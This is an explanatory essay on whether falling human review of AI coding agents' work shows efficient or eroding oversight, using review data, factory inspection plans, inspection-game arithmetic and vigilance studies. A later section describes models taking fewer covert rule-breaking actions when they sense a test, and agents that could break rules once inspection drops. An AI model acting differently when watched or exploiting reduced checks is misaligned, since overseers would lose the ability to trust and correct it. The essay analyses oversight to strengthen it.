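# Is falling human review effort a sign of maturing or of eroding AI oversight?

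## What is human review of AI, and how far has it fallen?

Human review of AI means people checking what an AI system has produced or is about to do. For example, a programmer using a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) allows or refuses the agent's request to delete a folder. An engineer reads a proposed change to a company's software before it joins the shared code. Outside auditors examine how a company trained and tested a model, and the company's own safety staff read samples of what its models have been doing.

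Most of the good data comes from software because agents were widely adopted there first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through its public programming interface. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

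Human review effort is the time and attention that people spend checking AI output or actions, in total or per item. Oversight is broader and includes all the people, tools and rules used to watch, correct or stop an AI system's behaviour. Assurance means producing evidence that a system or process can be relied on, and an audit is one form of it. An automated check is a program or AI model that reviews output or actions before a person does, or instead of a person.

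"Less review" can mean that people look at fewer items and let the rest through unread, or that they look at every item for less time. They may also step in less often while an agent works, or move the checking to another stage, for instance by letting the agent finish and then reading the result. Effort per item can also fall while total effort stays the same. A reviewer who still reads code for two hours a day after the volume triples spends two thirds less time on each item.

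Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much the number of human reviews can depend on the stage at which review happens. By default, it asks the user to approve every file it writes and every command it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative in which a classifier model labels each action acceptable or dangerous before it runs. Users who switch this on are asked for hardly any approvals. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes them less safe, which depends on how good the classifier is and how carefully they reviewed actions before. Willison, who writes about AI tools, thinks the manual approvals had little value because people who must press "OK" every few steps stop deciding anything.

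### Two readings of the decline

On the first reading, oversight is maturing. A factory inspects every part from a new supplier, then only a sample once the parts have proved good. Similarly, people can review less AI work because models make fewer mistakes and automated checks catch many of the rest, which leaves people free to focus on changes where a mistake would be serious. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026), a VentureBeat article, reports such a policy at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. According to Harjot Gill, the head of the company, most low-risk changes there ship without any human review. How much review engineers get depends on their record. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review gets a human reviewer until the record improves.

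The second reading is that reviewers have stopped looking, or can no longer judge what they see. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." On this reading, nothing may visibly go wrong for a while, because an error that a reviewer misses looks exactly like a correct item at the moment of approval.

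An escaped error is one that passes every check and takes effect. Oversight is efficient when human effort falls and escaped errors, weighted by harm, do not rise. It is eroded when human effort falls and the ability to find or correct errors falls too, even if no harm has appeared yet.

### The arithmetic of escaped errors

Three quantities fix how many errors escape:

**escaped errors = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

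Volume is the number of AI outputs, the error rate is the share of them that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of errors that checking finds. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are wrong, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Later, the model improves and produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, so there are 100 errors in both periods. The two later cases below differ only in whether the reviewers have kept up their catch rate.

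| | Outputs | Errors | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 92% |
| Later, reviewers as sharp as before | 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 99.2% |
| Later, reviewers mostly not looking | 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 | 99.8% |

The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer lets through. It rises from 92% to over 99% in both later cases because the model improved. The rate is 0.6 percentage points higher in the bad case than in the good one, which makes the worse reviewers look better even though four times as many errors escape. The table also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct item. Real reviewers do, which makes the rate even less informative.

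Under the same assumption, the approval rate equals 1 − (error rate × catch rate), so it depends only on the product of the two. An approval rate of 99.2% could result from a 1% error rate with reviewers who catch 80% of errors, or from a 4% error rate with reviewers who catch 20%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 20 errors would escape review in the first case and 320 in the second.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. That rate is consistent with careful review if about 7% of requests deserved refusal, but would suggest carelessness if many more did. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that as reviewers gained experience, approval of agents' code rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. The researchers lean towards fading attention as the cause, but acknowledge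 that they had no direct measure of whether the code had improved.

The table also shows that escaped errors, as a share of all outputs, fall from 2% at first to 0.8% in the bad later case. A quality measure expressed as a percentage can therefore improve while the catch rate falls by three quarters and the number of escaped errors quadruples.

Oversight can also be both efficient and eroded for a time. If the volume stays at 1,000 while the error rate falls to 1% and the catch rate to 20%, 8 errors escape, compared with 20 before. The team gets better results with less work, but it has lost most of its ability to find errors. If a new kind of task or a bad model update pushes the error rate back to 10%, 80 errors will escape. Good results while errors are rare are therefore weak evidence that reviewers can still catch them.

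The formula counts a misspelt label and a deleted customer database as one error each. To account for harm, a team has to apply the formula separately to each class of error and weight the results. This makes measurement harder, because the team has the fewest cases from which to estimate the catch rate for rare, serious errors. Volume is easy to count, but the other two terms depend on errors that nobody caught. A team can learn about those only by reviewing a sample again more thoroughly, or by placing known errors among real items ("seeded errors") and seeing how many the reviewers find.

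### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which draws on millions of interactions, is the largest so far on what users do when an agent works for them. Its comparisons of newer and experienced users come from Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop). Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

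This fits a change of method rather well. People who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it starts. Once approval is automatic, they can only stop a bad step by interrupting. Interruptions rose along with automatic approval, whereas they would probably have stayed flat or fallen if experienced users had merely lost interest. Anthropic takes the rise as a sign of some form of active monitoring. The staff figures fit too, because equally vigilant people will step in less often if the agent fails less often.

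The data don't show how vigilant users remain after the change, because nobody counted the errors they let pass. Interruptions on 9% of turns might cover nearly every turn that went wrong or only a small part of them. The rise in interruptions is also partly due to their replacing refusals. A user who used to refuse ten steps in a session and now interrupts twice is stepping in much less often, yet appears more active in the interruption figures. And the people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to stay, so comparing newcomers with veterans partly means comparing different people.

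Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (another 7%).

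Another result in the same study fits less well with the view that oversight is maturing. On the public programming interface, 87% of agent actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that experienced users, who delegate more, probably bring the harder tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a reason to think that complex work needs less checking. Most actions were low-stakes, though, with only 0.8% appearing irreversible, and Anthropic cannot see what review its customers do downstream.

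Interviews cover some of what the logs don't record. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits before the agent starts, for example by listing things it may never delete. They draw up a plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces. They watch it run. They also review the result afterwards, and they talked about this review more than the other three kinds.

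Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that slowness was the second most common reason for an interruption. "Active monitoring" may therefore often mean only noticing how long a run takes. One possible reason is that these developers gave their agents small, quick tasks, which left little to watch. That explanation weakens as tasks get longer. In Anthropic's data, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

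Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers take when they review an agent's finished work. They read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it. They take passing tests as proof that the code is right. They skim the output and the agent's summary for anything odd. When the work is unfamiliar to them, they trust the agent, which the researchers count as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The researchers call this oversight "efficient, not perfect" and say that people adopt it because full review does not fit into a working day, not because they are lazy.

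How much each shortcut weakens review depends on how well the substitute check shows whether the code is correct. One participant argued that people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. That position is coherent, but it is much weaker when the agent also writes the tests, as happened in some of these workflows. Another participant, who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That review was complete by any measure of effort, but a newcomer to Go will miss errors that an experienced Go programmer would see.

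Some of the unevenness was deliberate. A participant who worked on software that other teams depended on read and approved every line, while one who built throwaway demos let the agent "run wild". Mature oversight would distribute review effort in roughly this way. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common such habits are.

### What has happened to code review

Code review leaves better records. Programmers put a proposed change into a pull request, where colleagues can comment before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. They met the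 target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Total volume rose 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and the share they approved without comment stayed near 50%.

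The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, even though the company was producing far more code. That reviewer's silent approvals doubled. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

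There is little sign that reviewers scrutinized AI code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the company's AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. The labeled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Among changes that got a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, up from about 63 before volume rose sharply. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review. Whether that was good triage depends on which changes bypassed it, and He and colleagues advise firms to decide in advance which ones may.

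Reverts and follow-up bug fixes gave no sign that more errors were getting through. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one declined slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. In the week or two after an AI-labelled change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

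The caution is right, because a share can hold steady or fall while the catch rate collapses, as in the table above. With three times the volume, a nearly flat share also means many more reversals. And reversals count only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The growth in bug fixes could point the opposite way. At the levels of AI use reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

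One company with unlimited AI budgets can't represent the whole industry, but human review has declined similarly in public code. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations that do AI work in the open, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. For changes without detectable AI use, the share that got a human review has stayed at about 80% since early 2024. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. For accounts that use automation to push through changes in bulk, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about half to under 30%.

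Comments per line are a rough measure of how much attention reviewers pay. The number can fall even if they are just as attentive, because AI tools tend to write longer code and an AI reviewer may have already made the obvious remarks. Bodkin and colleagues treat a drop as a reason to investigate, not as proof of lost understanding.

Two other sources support this, though they are weaker evidence. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of what a risk-based policy would produce. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) comes from a vendor with an interest in the result, since its product quizzes reviewers on the changes they approve. In 77,949 merged pull requests,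 62% of approvals contained no text, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same projects in 2022. An approval without text may still follow a careful reading, but 509 of these arrived faster than anyone could have read the change.

Even when a person reviews code, AI may do part of the reading. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that they then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. A record of human approval therefore no longer shows whether the person read the code or a summary of it.

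Engineers' own reports are more reassuring about effort than about understanding. In November 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells automated review and so benefits from the finding that review is a bottleneck. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% at He and colleagues' company, unless many respondents count a quick approval as a manual review or work at firms that have changed less. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

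Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Risk-based review needs people who can tell which changes are risky, but 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which ones need a closer look. On the left-hand side of the formula, 22% said their organisations track defects that escape into live use, while 30% track how much AI usage they pay for and 24% keep no code review metrics.

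## When does a good record justify checking less?

Factories were reducing inspection of reliable products long before AI agents existed. From the 1940s, statisticians worked out exact rules for how far inspection could fall, with stated conditions for using them. All of the rules depend on inspectors finding most of the errors in what they check. Most of the rules also depend on errors occurring at a steady rate, whether or not anyone is checking.

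### Dodge's sampling plan

Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Labs, published an inspection plan for continuous production lines in 1943. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a fraction *f* of items, picked at random. At the first defect, the inspector returns to checking every item.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formulas. Call the share of defective items *p*. On average, a spell of full inspection lasts *u* items and a spell of sampling lasts *v* items:

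**u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ)**

**v = 1 / (fp)**

The inspector looks at every item during full inspection and at a fraction *f* of items during sampling. The long-run share of items inspected, *F*, is therefore:

**F = (u + fv) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)**

If the inspector replaces every defect found with a good item, a share **p(1 − F)** of the output is still defective.

When *i* = 100, *f* = 0.1 and 1% of items are defective, full inspection lasts about 173 items and sampling about 1,000. The inspector checks 23% of items, and 0.77% of the output is defective. If production improves until only 0.1% of items are defective, sampling lasts about 10,000 items. The inspector then checks 11% of items, and 0.09% of the output is defective. This is efficient oversight because effort has halved and fewer errors escape.

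The plan also limits how much defective output gets through. When production is very bad, the inspector stays on full inspection and removes nearly every defect, and when it is very good, there are few defects to miss. The worst case is an error rate of about 2.1%, at which 1.09% of the output is still defective after inspection. A factory can rely on that limit without knowing its own error rate, as long as the rate is steady.

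A run of 100 clean items is fairly weak evidence of a low error rate. At a 1% error rate, 37% of such runs would be clean, and at 3%, about 5% would be. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean items in a row rule out error rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that an agent makes a certain mistake less than once in 10,000 actions, a team needs to check about 30,000 actions carefully and find no such mistake.

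Some errors also escape before full inspection resumes. With one item in ten sampled, an average of nine defects get out before the inspector finds one. That may be tolerable for misspelt labels, but not for deleted customer databases. Manufacturers of dangerous goods avoid this problem by checking every item for the worst defects. *MIL-DTL-18714F (OS)*, a US military specification for primers (the small charges that set off ammunition), requires 100% inspection of critical characteristics unless the contract makes an exception.

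### An inspector who misses most errors

Dodge's formulas assume that the inspector recognises every defect. Suppose instead that the inspector catches only a fraction *h* = 20% of them, while 1% of items are still defective. The inspector now finds a defect in 0.2% of the items inspected. This replaces *p* in the formula for *F*, so the share of items inspected falls to 12%. The defective share of the output becomes *p*(1 − *hF*), which is 0.98%, up from 0.77% when the inspector recognises every defect.

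| True error rate | Catch rate | Error rate the inspector finds | Share inspected | Defects in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.98% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | almost 100% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 46% | 9.1% |

A perfect inspector checks items with a 0.2% defect rate, while a poor inspector, who catches only one defect in five, checks items with a 1% defect rate. Both find a defect in one inspected item out of 500. Dodge's rule counts every missed defect as a good item, so both get the same cut in inspection, even though more than five times as many defects escape the poor inspector.

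The lighter schedule accounts for few of the defects that get out here. If the poor inspector kept checking 23% of items, 0.95% of the output would still be defective. The greater danger is a later fall in quality. If the error rate jumped to 10%, a good inspector would return to checking almost everything, and in the long run almost no defects would get out. The poor inspector would check 46% of items, and 9.1% of the output would be defective. Even checking every item would only reduce that to 8%.

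More review therefore helps little when reviewers miss most of the errors in the work they check. Before a team treats a clean record as a reason to check less, it needs an estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch that doesn't come from the same reviews. For instance, it could plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

### Rules for relaxing and tightening

Factory inspectors often take a sample from each batch, or lot, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), better known as MIL-STD-105E, has normal, tightened and reduced levels of inspection, with rules for moving between them. The military has since withdrawn it, but Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026) traces today's international standard back to it.

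| Change in inspection | Main conditions in MIL-STD-105E |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept at least ten lots in a row with few defects in the samples, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot, or production becomes irregular or delayed |
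| Tightened to a complete stop | Inspectors reject five lots in total under tightened inspection; inspection resumes only after corrective action |

A producer needs ten good lots and steady production to earn reduced inspection, and can lose it with one bad lot. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later military standard, also requires the producer to have corrected the cause of the defects before returning from tightened to normal inspection.

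ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard, now rewards a good record further by letting inspectors skip whole lots, chosen at random, once both the producer and the product have qualified. But the standard covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, so a second process needs its own record.

By that standard, an AI model's record should probably end when its developer replaces the model. A new version is arguably a new production process, and so is an old version on a new kind of task. A team that followed the factory rules would return to normal inspection after each such change and hesitate to cut review during rapid growth. The company that He and colleagues studied instead let more changes skip human review while volume tripled.

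CodeRabbit's policy of tying review to each engineer's defect record is closer to a switching rule. It also has a useful safeguard, because careless approvals alone cannot keep a record clean if the defects are found later.

The factory rules are poorly suited to rare, serious errors. The Department of Defense warns that its sampling plans are unsuitable where defects number only a few per million. Samples of practical size would nearly always contain no defects, whether the true rate was one per million or ten per million.

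### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

*Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule for deciding whether to inspect. Suppose that a fraction *p* of items are defective, inspecting an item costs *k₁*, and repairing the damage from a defect found later costs *k₂*. Skipping inspection then costs *pk₂* per item on average. Inspecting everything is cheaper if *p* > *k₁/k₂*, and inspecting nothing is cheaper if *p* is below that ratio.

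In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit saves money only if more than 1% are bad. The actual rate is 0.015%, so testing them all wastes about 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 for a set with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. Checking every transaction saves money if more than 0.05% contain a mistake, so the store should check them all even though only 0.1% do.

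The rule has two conditions that AI work often fails to meet. First, a later test must catch every defect, so that skipping inspection makes errors more expensive to fix but never lets one through. This is roughly true of a coding mistake that will certainly break an automated test, but not of a security hole that no test covers, where missing the error means suffering all the harm it eventually causes. Second, the error rate must be stable. Even under "no inspection", the buyer keeps inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable.

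Deming's arithmetic also gives some support for abolishing poor checks. A perfect check costs the store 25 cents per transaction, and no check costs an average of 50 cents in later corrections. A check that catches one mistake in five costs 65 cents, because the store pays for the check and still has to correct four fifths of the mistakes. If users approve agents' requests as mechanically as Willison thinks, dropping the approvals may lose very little, though replacing them with a good check would still be better.

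### Conduct that responds to inspection

Unlike faulty circuits, people are less likely to fail when someone is checking them, and factory standards take advantage of this. According to ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, the international standard uses the rejection of lots to put economic and psychological pressure on producers to keep quality up.

Dodge's guarantee becomes much weaker once the error rate can respond to inspection. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the defects in the output even when the process is not steady, but with *i* = 100 and *f* = 0.1, the limit rises from 1.09% to 8.2%. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as the work of an all-knowing "evil demon". The demon delivers 100 good items to end full inspection, and then nothing but defects until the inspector happens to sample one. On average, nine defects get through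 in each cycle of 110 items.

Critics have called this case unrealistic. That criticism is fair for a machine tool, but less clearly fair for a contractor or for an AI agent that can tell when someone is checking.

Economists study such situations as inspection games, in which one party may break a rule and another decides how often to look. Suppose that an agent gains *b* from a violation that nobody notices and loses *c* if the inspector catches it. The inspector checks a share *r* of actions and catches a violation in a checked action with probability *h*. The chance of catching any given violation is then *rh*, and the agent can expect to gain:

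**(1 − rh)b − rhc**

Violating stops being profitable when this is zero or less, which requires:

**r ≥ b / (h(b + c))**

If the penalty for a violation is four times the gain, an inspector who catches 80% of the violations they check must check at least 25% of actions to deter violations. An inspector who catches 20% must check every action, and one who catches less than 20% can't deter violations even by checking everything.

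This formula doesn't include the agent's record. Ten thousand clean actions under 25% inspection could equally come from an agent that would never break the rules or from one that 25% inspection only just deters. If the inspector cuts inspection to 10% because of this record, the deterred agent starts breaking the rules. An inspection rate justified for honest mistakes can therefore be far too low for deliberate violations, even though the records look the same.

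The formula also assumes that the inspector commits to a rate. In the classical game, where neither side commits, *b* and *c* do not affect how often violations happen. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this a paradox. A harsher penalty makes violation less attractive, but the inspector responds by inspecting less often, until violation is worth the risk again. An overseer who checks less whenever violations become rare may fall into this pattern.

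A good record can justify checking an agent less when the agent would lose future benefits if caught. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, model an inspector who can check only one of two agents at a time, with a penalty too small for ordinary inspection to deter both. In the best scheme they find, agents earn tokens when the inspector checks them and finds no violation, and the agent with more tokens is checked less often. That agent has more to lose, because one detected violation brings inspection in every later period. The scheme relies on this deterrent and does not treat tokens as evidence of good character.

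That scheme eventually rewards the agent with a period without inspection, during which the agent violates the rule. The inspector accepts a few late violations to prevent many earlier ones. Solan and Zhao also describe an older proposal by Landsberger and Meilijson to audit taxpayers less often once they are found compliant. In equilibrium, the people who are audited less are the ones who cheat. Rewarding a good record with less checking can still reduce violations overall, but the people with the best current records may not be complying.

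It is unclear how much of this applies to AI models. Most of their errors are ordinary mistakes, for which Dodge's reasoning is the right starting point. But some conduct appears to depend on whether a model believes it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert, rule-breaking actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. Experiments that altered the reasoning indicated that this awareness contributed to the reduction.

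This weakens the assumption that checked actions represent unchecked ones, though it doesn't show that models weigh penalties like the agent in the game or value future freedom from inspection. Training could produce a similar effect without any calculation by the model, because developers who reward work that passes review also reward any errors reviewers miss.

### When volume outgrows the reviewers

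Even honest mistakes can do more total harm as their rate falls, if volume rises fast enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the example of a review agency whose submissions triple because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. To keep them level, the agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of its original level.

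Strain on reviewers, which Naito's example leaves out, makes matters worse. Suppose reviewers have time for 1,000 thorough reviews, each with an 80% chance of catching an error. With 1,000 submissions and a 10% error rate, they find 80 errors and miss 20. Submissions then triple and the error rate halves, so there are 150 errors. If the reviewers check 1,000 submissions at random and let the rest through, they find 40 errors and 110 escape. The number of errors found has halved, which looks like progress, but the number that escape has risen more than fivefold.

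Reviewers could instead spend a third as long on each submission, but Naito cites evidence from patent offices that suggests quality would fall. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Naito writes the constraint as *V × L ≤ C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewer time available. If the load *V × L* grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, a one-time doubling of capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load would delay it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth of the load helps more, so Naito proposes limits on how much each person may submit and how much work an institution admits to review.

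Naito has not calibrated the theory on real institutions, so the numbers are only illustrative. The theory is also meant for fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can establish that it is right. It fits software less well, because tests can check part of the work and a company controls how much it produces. The company in He and colleagues' study chose to double its engineers' output, and it could have tied that target to review capacity.

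AI reviewers are the obvious way to make review capacity grow as fast as volume. Naito objects that somebody accountable must then verify the AI reviewer's work, so human capacity is still the limit. This is too pessimistic about measurement, because the number of thorough reviews needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on volume. People can measure how many errors an AI reviewer lets through by re-examining a random sample of what it approved, but this doesn't remove the errors outside the sample. If experts re-examine 1,000 of a million approved items and find ten errors, they have a fair estimate that 1% are wrong, but roughly 9,990 errors remain in the items they did not read.

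## What happens to reviewers' attention when errors become rare?

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so a better AI model may get less reliable review. The factory formulas leave out this effect because they assume an inspector's catch rate is constant. Long sessions, the expectation of finding nothing, trust in the machine and too many approval requests can each reduce attention, and each calls for a different remedy.

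### Long sessions

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal such as a faint blip on a radar screen, declines over a session. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Someone watching an agent's commands scroll past is in the same position as a radar operator, so shorter shifts should help. The decline probably matters less for someone reading a finished pull request, who can look again, though testers also catch fewer errors as a session goes on.

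### Rare targets

Even people who aren't tired miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by having volunteers search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans and varying the share of pictures that contained a target. The researchers proposed that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers leads people to give up on each picture sooner.

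In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among up to 18 objects. Half of them could take back their previous answer. Wolfe describes another version in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, with 20 guns and knives hidden among either 40 or 1,000 bags.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. The trade article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives the miss rates.

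| Experiment | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% (targets in 50% of pictures) | 30% (1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (50%) | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (50%) | 10% (2%) |
| Guns and knives in bags | about 20% (50%) | about 40% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% (50%) | 30% (normal screening) |

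*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations), but rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other things (their sensitivity). Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts in the criterion, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

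When errors are rare, it can be sensible for reviewers to flag an item only if they are more suspicious of it than they would otherwise need to be. Suppose a reviewer gives each item a suspicion score, which averages 0 for correct items and 3 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If half the items are wrong, the reviewer gets the most verdicts right by flagging scores above 1.5, and misses 7% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, the best cut-off is about 3, and the reviewer misses 51%. With the old cut-off, the reviewer would flag about seven correct items for every real error. But minimising wrong verdicts is a poor goal when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. If it does ten times as much harm, the best cut-off falls to about 2.3 and the reviewer misses 23%.

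Some misses have causes other than a stricter criterion. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered in under three seconds, and many misses happened because they pressed "absent" out of habit and noticed the target a moment too late. This is why letting them correct their answers helped so much. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity caused radiologists' misses. The later mammography result suggests that rarity does affect radiologists, but through some other mechanism.

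Boredom may be part of why people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 60 people during a search task whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. They could not randomly assign people to daydream, so the evidence for causation is weaker than the title implies.

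The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who catches clumsy code every day could likewise be bad at noticing a rare change that deletes customer data.

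Even so, these experiments do not suggest that more errors will escape review as AI becomes more reliable. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, reviewers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 pictures containing 500, and 3 in 1,000 pictures containing 10. The lower catch rate offsets only a small part of the gain from having fewer targets. It matters more when the volume of work grows as fast as the error rate falls, or when the remaining errors are the serious ones. The experiments used pictures, and the effect could be larger or smaller for code, which takes minutes to read and some reasoning to judge.

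### Trust in the machine

The prevalence effect can occur without a machine, whereas automation bias arises because a machine has already proposed an answer, and can occur with the first suggestion. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers of medical images gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion misled them. Asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's might reduce automation bias, but it would not counter the effect of errors being rare.

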